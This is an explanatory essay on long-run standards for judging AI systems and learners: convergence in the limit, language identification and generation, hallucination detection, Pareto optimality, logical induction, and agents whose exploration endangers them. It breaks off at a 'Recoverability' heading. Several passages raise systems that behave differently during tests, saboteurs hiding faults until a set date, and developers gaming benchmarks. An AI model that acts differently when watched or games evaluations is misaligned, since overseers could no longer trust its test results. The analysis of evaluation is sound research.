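A system is right eventually, or *converges in the limit*, if in every situation that fits the evaluator's assumptions, it always gives the right answer after some point. It may make any finite number of mistakes before then, and there may be no sign that the last one has passed. Schulte (2001) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer (*Means-Ends Epistemology*).

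A stronger criterion would require the system to be right by a deadline n, set in advance, whatever the situation. No method can meet such a deadline for the ravens, because the first white one could be number n + 1. PAC learning does have such a deadline, since the same number of films is enough for any mix of patients. Even a known deadline can be too late to be useful. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (2001), Schulte observes that waiting for an answer that is certain is attractive if it will come tomorrow or next week, but that twenty years may seem too long.

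Some standards fall in between. Two of them apply to someone who assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence. Their beliefs converge *almost surely* if they fail to approach the truth only in cases with a total probability of zero. They converge *almost uniformly* if, after excluding cases with as small a total probability as one likes, the beliefs approach the truth at a common pace in all the rest, so one can set a deadline by which they will probably be close to the truth. Under the standard axioms of probability, each kind of convergence implies the other. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) studies weaker axioms and gives an example in which beliefs converge almost surely but not almost uniformly.

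### Aiming for the highest attainable standard

Philosophers have also lowered their standards step by step. According to van Fraassen, empiricists after David Hume largely accepted weaker criteria for knowledge. Charles Sanders Peirce claimed that induction about quantities always gradually approaches the truth. As Schulte explains, Hans Reichenbach claimed only that his rule for estimating the frequency of an event finds the right answer if there is one.

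Lin proposes a principle for deciding how far to go, which is to "strive for the highest achievable". In *Unified Inductive Logic*, Lin ranks three guarantees that a method might offer once it has enough evidence:

1. It gets exactly the right answer.
2. It has a high chance of getting exactly the right answer.
3. It has a high chance of getting close to the right answer.

What is attainable depends on the question. If any non-black raven would turn up eventually, answering yes until one appears and no from then on is guaranteed to end up with exactly the right answer about whether all ravens are black. For whether a coin is fair, the best anyone can get is a high chance of being right, because a fair coin and a biased one can produce the same endless sequence of heads and tails, and no method can be right about both. For how biased the coin is, a method can only get close. There are more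 possible biases than possible finite records of tosses, so some biases will never be the answer a given method produces.

Evaluators estimate an AI system's error rate from a limited number of trials, as they would the bias of a coin, so they shouldn't be criticised just for reporting a margin of error.

The principle requires a ranking of standards, and sometimes it isn't clear which of two is higher. For example, neither an average error rate of at most 1% across all hospitals nor a rate of at most 3% at each hospital implies the other. The principle also requires a right answer, which Lin notes is typically missing in *unsupervised learning*, where a program looks for patterns, such as natural groupings, in unlabelled data. AI-written philosophical essays may pose the same problem.

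The main objection is that even the highest attainable standard may be too weak to guide a decision. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, traces a version of this to Rudolf Carnap, who complained in 1945 that long-run norms do not help in the short run. A method that will eventually be right can still give any answer about the first thousand ravens.

Lin replies that people should keep raising the standard for as long as it remains attainable, rather than settle for the first one they can attain. For the ravens, they can add *stability*, which means that a method never abandons the right answer once it has given it. Suppose a method answers "no" to whether all ravens are black, even though every raven observed so far is black. If every later raven is black too, the method must switch to "yes" at some point to converge. But the next raven after the switch could be white, in which case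 the method gave the right answer and then abandoned it, so it isn't stable. A method that is both stable and convergent therefore never draws this perverse conclusion, even after one raven.

This is a good reply to the complaint that long-run standards permit any behaviour in the short run. It doesn't show when to decide, however, because a method that gives no answer for the first million ravens can still be stable and convergent. Schulte adds speed as an aim, which rules out pointless waiting. But the fastest method is to conclude that all ravens are black before observing any, since nothing could be quicker if that is true. An evaluator who reasoned the same way would declare an AI medical assistant free of fatal errors before the first test.

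These standards measure how well a method finds the truth, but they don't account for the consequences of acting on a mistake. Lin presents the principle only as a minimum requirement and leaves people free to pursue other aims. A hospital can therefore accept the principle and still decide that the best attainable evidence is not good enough to justify using the assistant.

### A criterion that every system meets

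*Pareto optimality* is one of several criteria that computer scientists have proposed for an ideal agent, where an agent is a system that takes actions and receives rewards. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. It also proves that the condition is met by AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed to work in any computable environment.

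Pareto optimality guarantees little. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a Pareto optimal agent, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would drive much better, but it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving, so the agent would still count as Pareto optimal.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the environments include all computable ones, every agent is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing.

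Leike and Hutter's proof starts with a rival that does better than some agent in one environment. The two must at some point act differently after the same history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as the first one does, and no reward to any other. The rival does worse there, so it cannot match or beat the first agent in every environment. The buddy environment is computable, so it is always in the class. It is also quite simple, so excluding complicated environments would not fix the criterion.

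Pareto optimality excludes some agents when the class of environments is small enough. In a class with one environment, for example, only the best agents are Pareto optimal. In larger classes, the criterion can fail to exclude agents because it counts bizarre environments equally with ordinary ones.

A natural remedy is to give each environment a weight and compare average rewards, but the result depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter show that some weights give a policy of doing nothing almost the highest possible intelligence score, and others give AIXI almost the lowest. Averages over AI benchmarks also depend on weights, though usually much less.

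Leike and Hutter also consider a criterion for eventual success, which requires an agent's average shortfall from the best it could still achieve to shrink to zero. Not every agent meets this criterion, but an agent can meet it by walking into a trap. For example, an AI investor that loses all its money on the first day, and can never get more, will afterwards do as well as anyone could in its position. They leave open what a good criterion for generally intelligent agents would be.

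### Five questions to ask about a criterion

The following questions are a working checklist rather than an established test. A criterion is useless if every system meets it or no system can. The remaining questions are more often matters of degree.

1. *Can the criterion be met?* An evaluator who demands proof from black-box tests that a program never errs will usually be asking for the impossible. The same is true of a deadline for finding out whether all ravens are black.

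2. *Does it exclude incapable systems?* An evaluator can check this by imagining a useless system, such as one that does nothing or always says 50%, and seeing whether it passes. Pareto optimality over all computable environments fails this check, and so do some long-run tests of forecasting.

3. *Does it bear on the decision?* A promise that an adviser will be right eventually does not help a funder who must decide in three months. Low regret relative to the funder's present advisers is more useful, since they are the alternative.

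4. *Can its assumptions be checked?* A hospital can compare this year's patients with last year's, and so find some evidence about whether its films still come from the same distribution. It is much harder to check that no fault is hiding from every test. The regret bound needs little more than losses within a known range and prompt answers, both of which are easy to confirm.

5. *Does it hold when systems are optimised to meet it?* A developer can raise a score on a fixed set of questions by training a model on the answers, which may not improve the model at anything else. Regret can do better in this respect. Park and colleagues trained models directly to reduce regret, and this helped in cases where language models had failed. For a very simple model, they proved that such training can lead to an already known method that guarantees low regret against any sequence of losses. But if developers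 can also choose the comparison group, they can achieve low regret by choosing poor advisers.

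## What does it mean to succeed in the limit?

To succeed in the limit is to be right eventually, without necessarily knowing it. Philosophers developed this standard to judge scientific methods, and computer scientists later used it to study how a learner can pick up a language from examples.

### From Peirce to Gold

Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who has often seen the tide rise and concludes that it will rise every half-day forever. As Lin recounts, Peirce thought this conclusion was justified because the Greek's method "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". If the tide ever fails to rise, the Greek will notice and change his mind.

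Reichenbach applied a similar standard to frequencies, and in the 1960s his student Hilary Putnam turned it into a general way of comparing methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), Putnam used it to argue that Carnap's rules for inductive reasoning detected general patterns less reliably than other methods. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold used the same standard to study what a learner could work out about a language.

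Suppose a method gives an answer aₜ after each observation t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The method succeeds in the limit if, for every endless record of observations that its assumptions allow, there is a time t* such that aₜ is right for every t ≥ t*. The time t* can differ from record to record.

### What an endless record can settle

Suppose an evaluator watches an AI system handle an endless series of cases and writes P for each pass and F for each failure. A claim about this record is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, some finite part of the record proves it. A claim is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite part of the record disproves it.

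There are also weaker versions. A claim is *verifiable in the limit* if some method settles on "yes" when the claim is true and never settles on "yes" when it is false. It is *refutable in the limit* if some method settles on "no" when the claim is false and never settles on "no" when it is true.

| Claim about the record | Verifiable | Refutable | Verifiable in the limit | Refutable in the limit |
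|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fails at least once | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It never fails | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It fails exactly twice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It fails only finitely often | No | No | Yes | No |
| It fails infinitely often | No | No | No | Yes |
| Its long-run failure rate is exactly r | No | No | No | No |

The record PPPF refutes the claim that the system never fails, but PPPP does not verify it, because an F could come next. As with the black ravens, an evaluator can still succeed in the limit by answering "yes" until the first F and "no" from then on, which takes at most one change of mind. For the claim that the system fails exactly twice, the evaluator answers "no" until the second F, then "yes", and then "no" again if a third F occurs.

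The claim that the system fails only finitely often matters to developers who fix each bug they find and hope to run out. The record PFPFF could continue with nothing but passes, which would make the claim true, or with a failure in every other case, which would make it false. No finite record can therefore prove or disprove it. But the evaluator can answer "yes" after every pass and "no" after every failure:

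| Record | P | F | P | F | F | P | P | P | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | … |

If the failures eventually stop, the answers settle on "yes". If the failures never stop, "no" keeps recurring, so the answers don't settle on "yes". They may not settle on "no" either, since the record PFPFPF… makes them alternate forever.

A cleverer method cannot fix this. Suppose some method settled on "no" whenever the failures go on forever, and never did so when they run out. An adversary could defeat it as follows:

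1. Write F until the method answers "no". It must do so eventually, because a record of nothing but Fs contains endless failures.
2. Write P until the method gives some other answer. It must do this too, because otherwise it would have settled on "no" although the failures had run out.
3. Return to step 1 and write at least one more F.

The result might begin FFFPPFPPPPFF. It contains infinitely many failures, but the method abandons "no" again and again.

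Background knowledge can make such a question solvable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ornithologist who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Similarly, an evaluator might know that a system will end up either always passing or always failing. The evaluator can then start with either answer and switch whenever more than 70% of all cases so far favour the other. This succeeds in the limit because there are only finitely many exceptions, so their share of the cases shrinks as more cases come in.

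Failure rates are harder because a long-run rate may not exist. If every tenth case is a failure, the running failure rate is 9.1% after 99 cases (9/99) and 10% after 100 (10/100). These swings shrink as the record grows, and the running rate approaches 10%. But if 4,990 of the 9,900 cases after the first 100 were failures, the rate would rise to 50%, and 40,000 passes in a row would then bring it back to 10%. If swings of this size went on forever, the running rate would never settle near a single value.

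Even an evaluator who is sure that a long-run rate exists cannot verify in the limit that it is exactly 10%. An adversary can steer the running rate towards 11% until the method outputs something other than "yes", then towards 10.5% until it does so again, then towards 10.25%, and so on. The long-run rate is then exactly 10%, but the method never settles on "yes". This matters little if the evaluator only needs to know whether the rate is above or below a 10% threshold. Unless the long-run rate is exactly 10%, the running rate eventually stays on the correct side of the threshold.

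When cases come at random, statisticians instead require the chance of a right answer to approach 100% as the sample grows, but that chance can fall along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that would have a 90% chance of recognising an effective vaccine with 1,000 patients but only an 80% chance with 1,500. Common statistical methods can have such reversals, although in many problems statisticians can keep them small.

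### Why a learner may never identify a language

In Gold's model, a *language* is any set of strings, such as the set of all grammatical English sentences. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is true. It sees strings from the true language one at a time, in any order, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, it guesses a candidate. It never sees a string marked as invalid and is never told whether its guess was right. Gold had children in mind, who hear mostly valid sentences and rarely get corrections.

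Gold proved that for many simple families of languages, no learner can succeed in the limit. One such family is the regular languages, the languages that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, give an example that uses numbers instead of strings. In a version with positive whole numbers, the true set contains either all of them or all but one. An adversary can prevent any learner from settling on the right answer:

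1. Show 2, 3, 4 and so on, leaving out 1. If this continued forever, the true set would be "all but 1", so the learner must guess that at some point.
2. As soon as it does, show 1. If the largest number so far is 57, leave out 58 and continue with 59, 60, 61 until the learner guesses "all but 58".
3. Show 58, leave out the next number that has not yet appeared, and repeat.

Every number appears eventually, so the true set is "all numbers", but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often. If the learner follows fixed rules, anyone who knows them can work out the adversary's whole sequence in advance. The sequence is therefore one possible order of the examples, and it doesn't require a real opponent.

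In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which identification is possible. Every language L on the list must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings from L such that no other language on the list both contains the tell-tale and lies entirely inside L.

For example, suppose each candidate consists of some number n and all larger numbers. Then n alone is a tell-tale, and the learner can guess the set that starts at the smallest number seen so far. In the example with one missing number, the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers omits some number m, so the candidate "all but m" contains that finite set while lying inside the set of all numbers.

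If every candidate has a tell-tale, the learner can name the first candidate on its list that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. A wrong candidate that lacks some string of the true language is ruled out when that string appears. If a wrong candidate contains the true language plus other strings, it never qualifies, because its tell-tale includes at least one string outside the true language. The learner therefore settles on the true language. A learner that is a computer program also needs a way to compute the tell-tales.

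### Producing valid strings without knowing the language

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) require less of the learner, which only has to produce a string after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the true language and has not yet appeared among the examples. As in Gold's model, it gets no feedback.

They prove that a single algorithm can do this for every *countable* collection of infinite languages, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. In the example with one missing number, the learner can always answer with one more than the largest number so far. If 58 is missing, the examples will eventually include a number larger than 58, and every answer after that will be valid, though the learner never finds out whether a number is missing.

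The learner could get stuck if it produces strings from the first candidate on the list until an example rules that candidate out, and then moves on to the next. No example would ever rule out a candidate that contains the true language and more.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by looking for smaller and smaller candidates. After t examples, the learner takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the previous critical one. The learner picks the last critical candidate and produces a new string from it.

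Suppose the true language is number z on the list. Earlier candidates that are missing any of its strings eventually drop out, and from then on the true language is always critical. Once t is also at least z, the last critical candidate is either the true language or a subset of it, so every new string the learner generates from it is valid. The learner still cannot tell which candidate is the true language.

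The learner may give up breadth to achieve this, drawing its strings from an ever smaller part of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) compares this to mode collapse, where an AI model produces only a few kinds of output. Later work measures breadth by *density*. For example, if the true set is all whole numbers, a learner that produces only even numbers has a density of one half. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) allows errors to continue forever but sets minimums for the share of outputs that are valid and the share of the language that they cover.

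*Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) extends the theory to collections too large for any numbered list. It gives an exact condition under which generation is possible, but not a time by which it must succeed.

### Short lists, limited memory and numbers of examples

Identification becomes easier if the learner can make several guesses at once and only one has to be right. In the example with one missing number, Charikar and colleagues show that two guesses are enough. One is always "all numbers", and the other is "all but the smallest number not yet seen". If 58 is missing, the second guess settles on "all but 58" once the numbers from 1 to 57 have appeared.

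If up to two numbers may be missing, two guesses are no longer enough, but three are. In general, k guesses are enough exactly when one can divide the candidates into k groups, each of which a learner could identify with a single guess. For some collections, no finite number of guesses is enough.

Charikar and colleagues also consider examples drawn independently from one distribution. If k guesses are enough in the limit, the chance that all of them are wrong can fall exponentially with the number of examples. But how quickly it becomes small depends on the distribution. Suppose the true language contains either all strings or only those of even length. If it contains all strings but only one example in a billion has odd length, the learner may need about a billion examples to find out.

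*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* by Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) studies learners with bounded memory. One kind sees only the current example and outputs an infinite set of strings. It succeeds if, from some point on, every set it outputs lies inside the true language. Such a learner can succeed for every countable collection of languages, provided no example repeats infinitely often.

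Memory matters more for breadth. With five candidates, a learner without memory can guarantee a density of at most one sixth for infinitely many of its outputs. Remembering the last thousand examples does not improve this guarantee, because an adversary can separate the informative examples with long uninformative stretches. A learner that chooses which examples to keep can guarantee a density of one third with one example and one half with two, and can cover the whole language with three. Evaluators who store logs of an AI system's behaviour face a similar choice, and the result is a reason to keep revealing incidents rather than the most recent ones.

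A learner that must identify a language while remembering only its last guess can fail with just three candidate languages. But it can succeed for every finite collection of candidates if its final answer may differ from the true language by finitely many strings. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formal proofs on this subject, uses the same three candidates to study a learner whose own outputs may later appear among its examples. Such a learner can fail even with unlimited memory if it must follow fixed rules and choose its outputs from the list of candidates.

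The number of examples needed can also be a serious obstacle. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that for a finite list of languages, some fixed number of different examples is always enough for generation. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask how large that number is. Suppose two languages have exactly 1,000 strings in common, and these are the first 1,000 examples. Any new string the learner produces then lies outside at least one of the languages, which may be the true one. The learner therefore needs at least 1,001 examples.

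Simple languages can share a finite but enormous number of strings. For some families of four regular languages, 2^(n⁴) examples are not enough, even though the number of states a machine needs to recognise each language grows only in proportion to n. With n = 10, that is 2^10,000 examples, which has more than 3,000 digits when written out.

For context-free languages, which have somewhat richer grammars, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples even for every pair of grammars. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any program into two grammars that have exactly 2ᵗ strings in common if the program stops after t steps. An algorithm that always found a sufficient number of examples could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

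These are worst cases, and real languages may be much easier. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) extends this work to learners that get noisy examples or receive prompts and feedback.

### What carries over to evaluating AI

An evaluator who watches an AI system is also a learner, trying to work out which kind of system it is. The candidates include a system that never makes a false statement and a system that makes exactly one.

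Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether an evaluator can tell if a language model ever produces a false statement. The evaluator starts with a collection of candidate languages, each a possible set of all true statements. It sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. The researchers prove that the evaluator can reach the right verdict in the limit for exactly those collections in which a learner can identify the true language in the limit.

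One half of the proof is simple, because an evaluator who can identify the true statements can compare the model's outputs with them. For the other half, suppose a reliable detector of false statements exists. A learner can then go through its list of candidates and use the detector to check whether a model that produced exactly the statements in each one would ever be wrong. Candidates that include false statements fail this check, and the examples rule out those that omit true ones. The learner settles on the first candidate that passes both tests, which is the true one.

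The result is very different if the evaluator also sees false statements labelled as false. The evaluator can then answer "no errors" until one of these statements turns out to be among the model's outputs. This works for every collection, and the evaluator doesn't need a list of candidates. But it assumes that every possible false statement eventually appears with the correct label.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. It is a good reason to collect known errors as well as correct answers, but it helps much less in philosophy or research strategy, where people cannot reliably label answers as correct or incorrect.

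If an evaluator can score every case, the earlier classification of claims applies directly. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) puts program testing in the same category as learning a formal language, because in both, evidence eventually rules out wrong hypotheses but never confirms the right one.

An evaluator can also settle some questions without ever having the whole truth. Kelly and Glymour (1989), in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, distinguish reaching the complete truth all at once from settling each question at some time. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, an evaluator who tries the possible inputs one after another will eventually learn whether the program fails on any given input, but may never know the full set of inputs on which it fails. It therefore makes sense to test the most important inputs first.

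Some questions stay open no matter how much behaviour the evaluator sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Glymour that no amount of evidence about stimuli and responses can distinguish between certain possible structures of the human mind. The same is true of two AI systems that work differently inside but respond identically to every input. To distinguish them, an evaluator would have to look inside or make further assumptions.

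Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result carries over less well. It shows that a successful learner exists, but it doesn't show that any actual language model is one. Companies don't train models by searching a numbered list of languages for critical candidates. If a developer claims that a model will eventually stop producing false statements, no finite number of errors could refute the claim, because it allows for any finite number of them. The theorems also assume that the truth is on the list and does not change, but an evaluator may not have thought of the right kind of system, and a developer may update the system during the test.

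Another reason for caution is that most of these results concern the worst possible order of examples. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1998) made a related complaint about Kelly's book on this kind of theory. In *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, he called the distance between the theory and actual scientific practice "enormous". He pointed out that most statisticians are satisfied with a result that holds with probability one, whereas Kelly wanted results that hold in every possible case.

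Suppes is right when an evaluator draws cases at random to estimate an error rate, and bounds for random samples are then more useful than any result about adversaries. His objection is weaker when someone may have hidden a fault on purpose, or when the system may behave differently during tests. The order of the evidence may then be far from random, and a method that fails only on very unlikely records could fail on the one the evaluator sees.

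## What does a guarantee about the long run tell an evaluator now?

Suppose a developer promises that its AI adviser will eventually stop making mistakes on a certain kind of question, and a research funder has time to check 1,000 answers. The check can neither confirm nor refute the promise, because the adviser could get all 1,000 wrong and never make another mistake, or get all 1,000 right and start making mistakes at question 1,001 and never stop.

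The same argument works for a record of any length n. A system that is eventually right remains so if its first n answers are replaced with any others, because the criterion concerns only what happens after some point. For the same reason, a system that keeps making mistakes forever still fails after such a change. Any record of n answers could therefore come from a system that meets the criterion or from one that doesn't. An evaluator who has only the record must give both systems the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them.

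So a promise of eventual success cannot by itself justify accepting or rejecting a system on a given date. The funder may still find 1,000 correct answers encouraging, but only because they also believe something else, such as that systems rarely change suddenly. Carnap raised a version of this objection to long-run norms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a later one by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Defenders of long-run criteria mostly accept the objection but reply that the criteria have other uses or can be strengthened.

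### Ruling out methods that can never succeed

A long-run criterion is more useful for judging a method whose rules the evaluator can read. Suppose an evaluator is sure that a system will either pass every case, or pass until some unknown case and fail every case after that, perhaps because a saboteur has set a date. The evaluator could use a method that has them conclude "it always passes" until the first failure, or one that has them always conclude that the failures will start with the next case. Both conclusions fit any record without failures. But if the system always passes, an evaluator using the second method will never conclude that it does, so the evaluator can reject this method before running any tests.

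The encyclopedia applies this reasoning to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, which might all be green or might turn out to be blue after some date. It also uses the reasoning against a sceptic who never generalises, and so would never conclude that all ravens are black even if they were.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't exclude much. A method that predicts imminent failure for the first million cases and then switches to "it always passes" still succeeds in the limit.

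### Limiting changes of mind

A stronger guarantee limits how often a method may change its answer. Suppose a program has three modules, and an evaluator wants to know how many are faulty. Every faulty module will produce an error at some point, and engineers can trace each error to its module. The evaluator can simply answer with the number of faulty modules found so far:

| Cases run | Faulty modules found | Answer | Changes of mind so far | Changes still possible |
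|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 39 | None | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 40 to 899 | B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 900 to 5,999 | A and B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6,000 onwards | A, B and C | 3 | 3 | 0 |

This method changes its answer at most three times, and no reliable method can guarantee fewer changes. An adversary could show no errors until the method answers "none", which it must eventually do because all the modules might be sound. The adversary could then reveal one faulty module, wait for the answer "one", and continue in the same way until the method has changed its answer three times.

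At case 6,000 the evaluator knows that the answer is final, so a limit on changes of mind can sometimes justify a verdict on a particular date. In this example, it can justify only the worst verdict. As long as the program has made no errors, all three changes remain possible, however many cases it has passed.

The encyclopedia describes a general way to find the smallest number of changes that a method can guarantee. Every hypothesis that some finite record could prove gets rank 0. Any hypothesis that a finite record could prove once those are set aside gets rank 1, and so on. Here "three faulty modules" has rank 0, "two" has rank 1, "one" has rank 2 and "none" has rank 3. The highest rank, 3, is the number of changes needed.

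A method that achieves this minimum must either give the highest-ranked hypothesis that still fits the evidence or give no answer. It may not guess that one module is faulty before any errors appear. The limit on changes therefore restricts what a method may conclude early on, which answers part of Salmon's objection.

A limit on changes of mind doesn't make a method quick. When researchers infer causes from correlations, several equally simple explanations may fit the data, and a method that minimises changes of mind then has to wait for more evidence. A limit can also be too large to be informative. In the particle physics problem of finding laws that explain why certain reactions never occur, the limit equals the number of known particles, which the encyclopedia puts at about 200. A physicist who had changed theories five times would learn little from that limit about how many changes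 were left.

### Deadlines and rates

Another way to strengthen a long-run guarantee is to add a deadline by which the method will be right whatever the situation. Lin calls this *uniform* convergence.

Deadlines usually come from background knowledge. If engineers know that any faulty module will produce an error within 5,000 cases, the evaluator's answer is final after case 5,000. A record without errors then proves that all three modules are sound. But someone has to justify the figure of 5,000 on grounds other than the record of passes.

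A *rate of convergence* is often easier to get. It limits the error that can remain after a given amount of evidence. For example, the regret bound for combining advisers limits average regret per round to at most 0.034 after 1,000 rounds. An evaluator can decide whether that is good enough without waiting for the error to reach zero.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a long-run criterion for forecasting statements that take a long time to check, using examples from mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%. But standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement cannot be less probable than one it follows from. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be certain of the digit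 immediately.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace this ideal with a market:

1. *Prices.* Each day, a computer program sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%.
2. *Proofs.* A separate process publishes a growing list of proved statements, like mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database.
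3. *Traders.* A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Its orders must also vary smoothly with the prices.
4. *Exploitation.* Each day, one can value a trader's holdings in every possible world that simple logic does not yet exclude, given the statements proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.
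5. *The criterion.* The pricing program is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the program prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares that are now worth $10. The trader then gains another 50 cents every day without limit, having never risked more than $5. A logical inductor cannot keep the price at 50 cents forever, and its price for any provable statement must approach $1.

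The price of every other statement must also settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60, and repeat this forever.

The criterion even restricts prices for statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose mathematicians can prove that at least one of two statements is true but can never prove either one. A trader who buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays $5 for holdings that are worth at least $10 once that proof appears.

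A program could meet the first of these requirements by waiting for proofs, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor does better. For any sequence of provable statements that a computer can write down quickly, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, often long before a proof is available. This holds even if each statement takes far longer to prove than the last. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying shares in these statements cheaply and waiting for the proofs. Similarly, if no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

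"Logical Induction" also proves that logical inductors exist. Its program simulates a growing pool of traders and limits how much each can lose. On day n it searches for prices at which the pool can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the pool's total gain always stays below $1. Such prices exist because traders' orders vary smoothly with prices. If orders could jump at a particular price, a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents" could leave the program with no workable price, since traders would buy below 50 cents and sell at or above it.

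The guarantees have no usable deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give, for every provable statement, a day by which its price will be within a given distance of $1. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses a deadline. No algorithm can decide provability for theories rich enough to describe computer programs.

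The short-run objection also applies in full, because changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a program is a logical inductor. A funder could therefore never use a three-month trial to find out whether a program is one. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Their criterion is better suited to studying what good reasoning would be like than to testing a product. For example, *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using the criterion to describe how one program might estimate, before finding a proof, whether another will cooperate.

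*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers claims such as "some version of this program will never fail", which are hard to bet on however long one waits, because no finite record can prove or disprove them. Settling bets each day by checking whether any version released so far has a perfect record can favor a false claim every time. Suppose the developer releases a new version every day and each version fails a week after its release. The newest version always has a perfect record, so the daily check always supports the claim, even though every version eventually fails.

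### Agents that explore until something breaks

Logical induction concerns beliefs, but many AI systems also act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a related criterion for decisions. Roughly, an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. The testing requirement is reasonable if the agent loses only one round's reward when a test fails, but some tests could destroy the agent.

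The same problem affects a better-known criterion, *asymptotic optimality*. Write V\* for the highest reward an agent could expect from its current position, and V for what it will actually get on average. Both count later rewards for less and lie between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in some class,

V\* − V → 0

as time passes. In the strong version, this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, only its average over time has to.

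In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that picks an environment at random, weighted by how probable each one seems, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. They proved that the expected gap between its performance and optimal performance shrinks to zero. They compare this result to PAC learning without a known rate, and think that concrete convergence rates are probably impossible for such broad classes of environments.

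In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed that meeting the criterion can be dangerous. Suppose a robot has pressed a red button 50 times without benefit. There is a computable environment with the same history in which the 51st press would bring the maximum reward forever. The robot has to do well in that environment too, and it can't rule it out without pressing the button. The same reasoning applies after any number of presses, so the robot must keep pressing the button forever, although it may do so less and less often.

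If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they call an agent that can no longer cause it "incapacitated". They reason that a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself, so losing that ability means losing many others. The result is harmless for a chess program that could never destroy itself in the first place.

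The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that has already found such a reward and could safely stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents known when they wrote would keep exploring even in that case.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up asymptotic optimality. In another of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. An agent that maximises its expected reward tries the second action early. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and trying again is no longer worth losing the safe reward. The agent may therefore miss a better option forever,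 but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploring is dangerous.

### Recoverability

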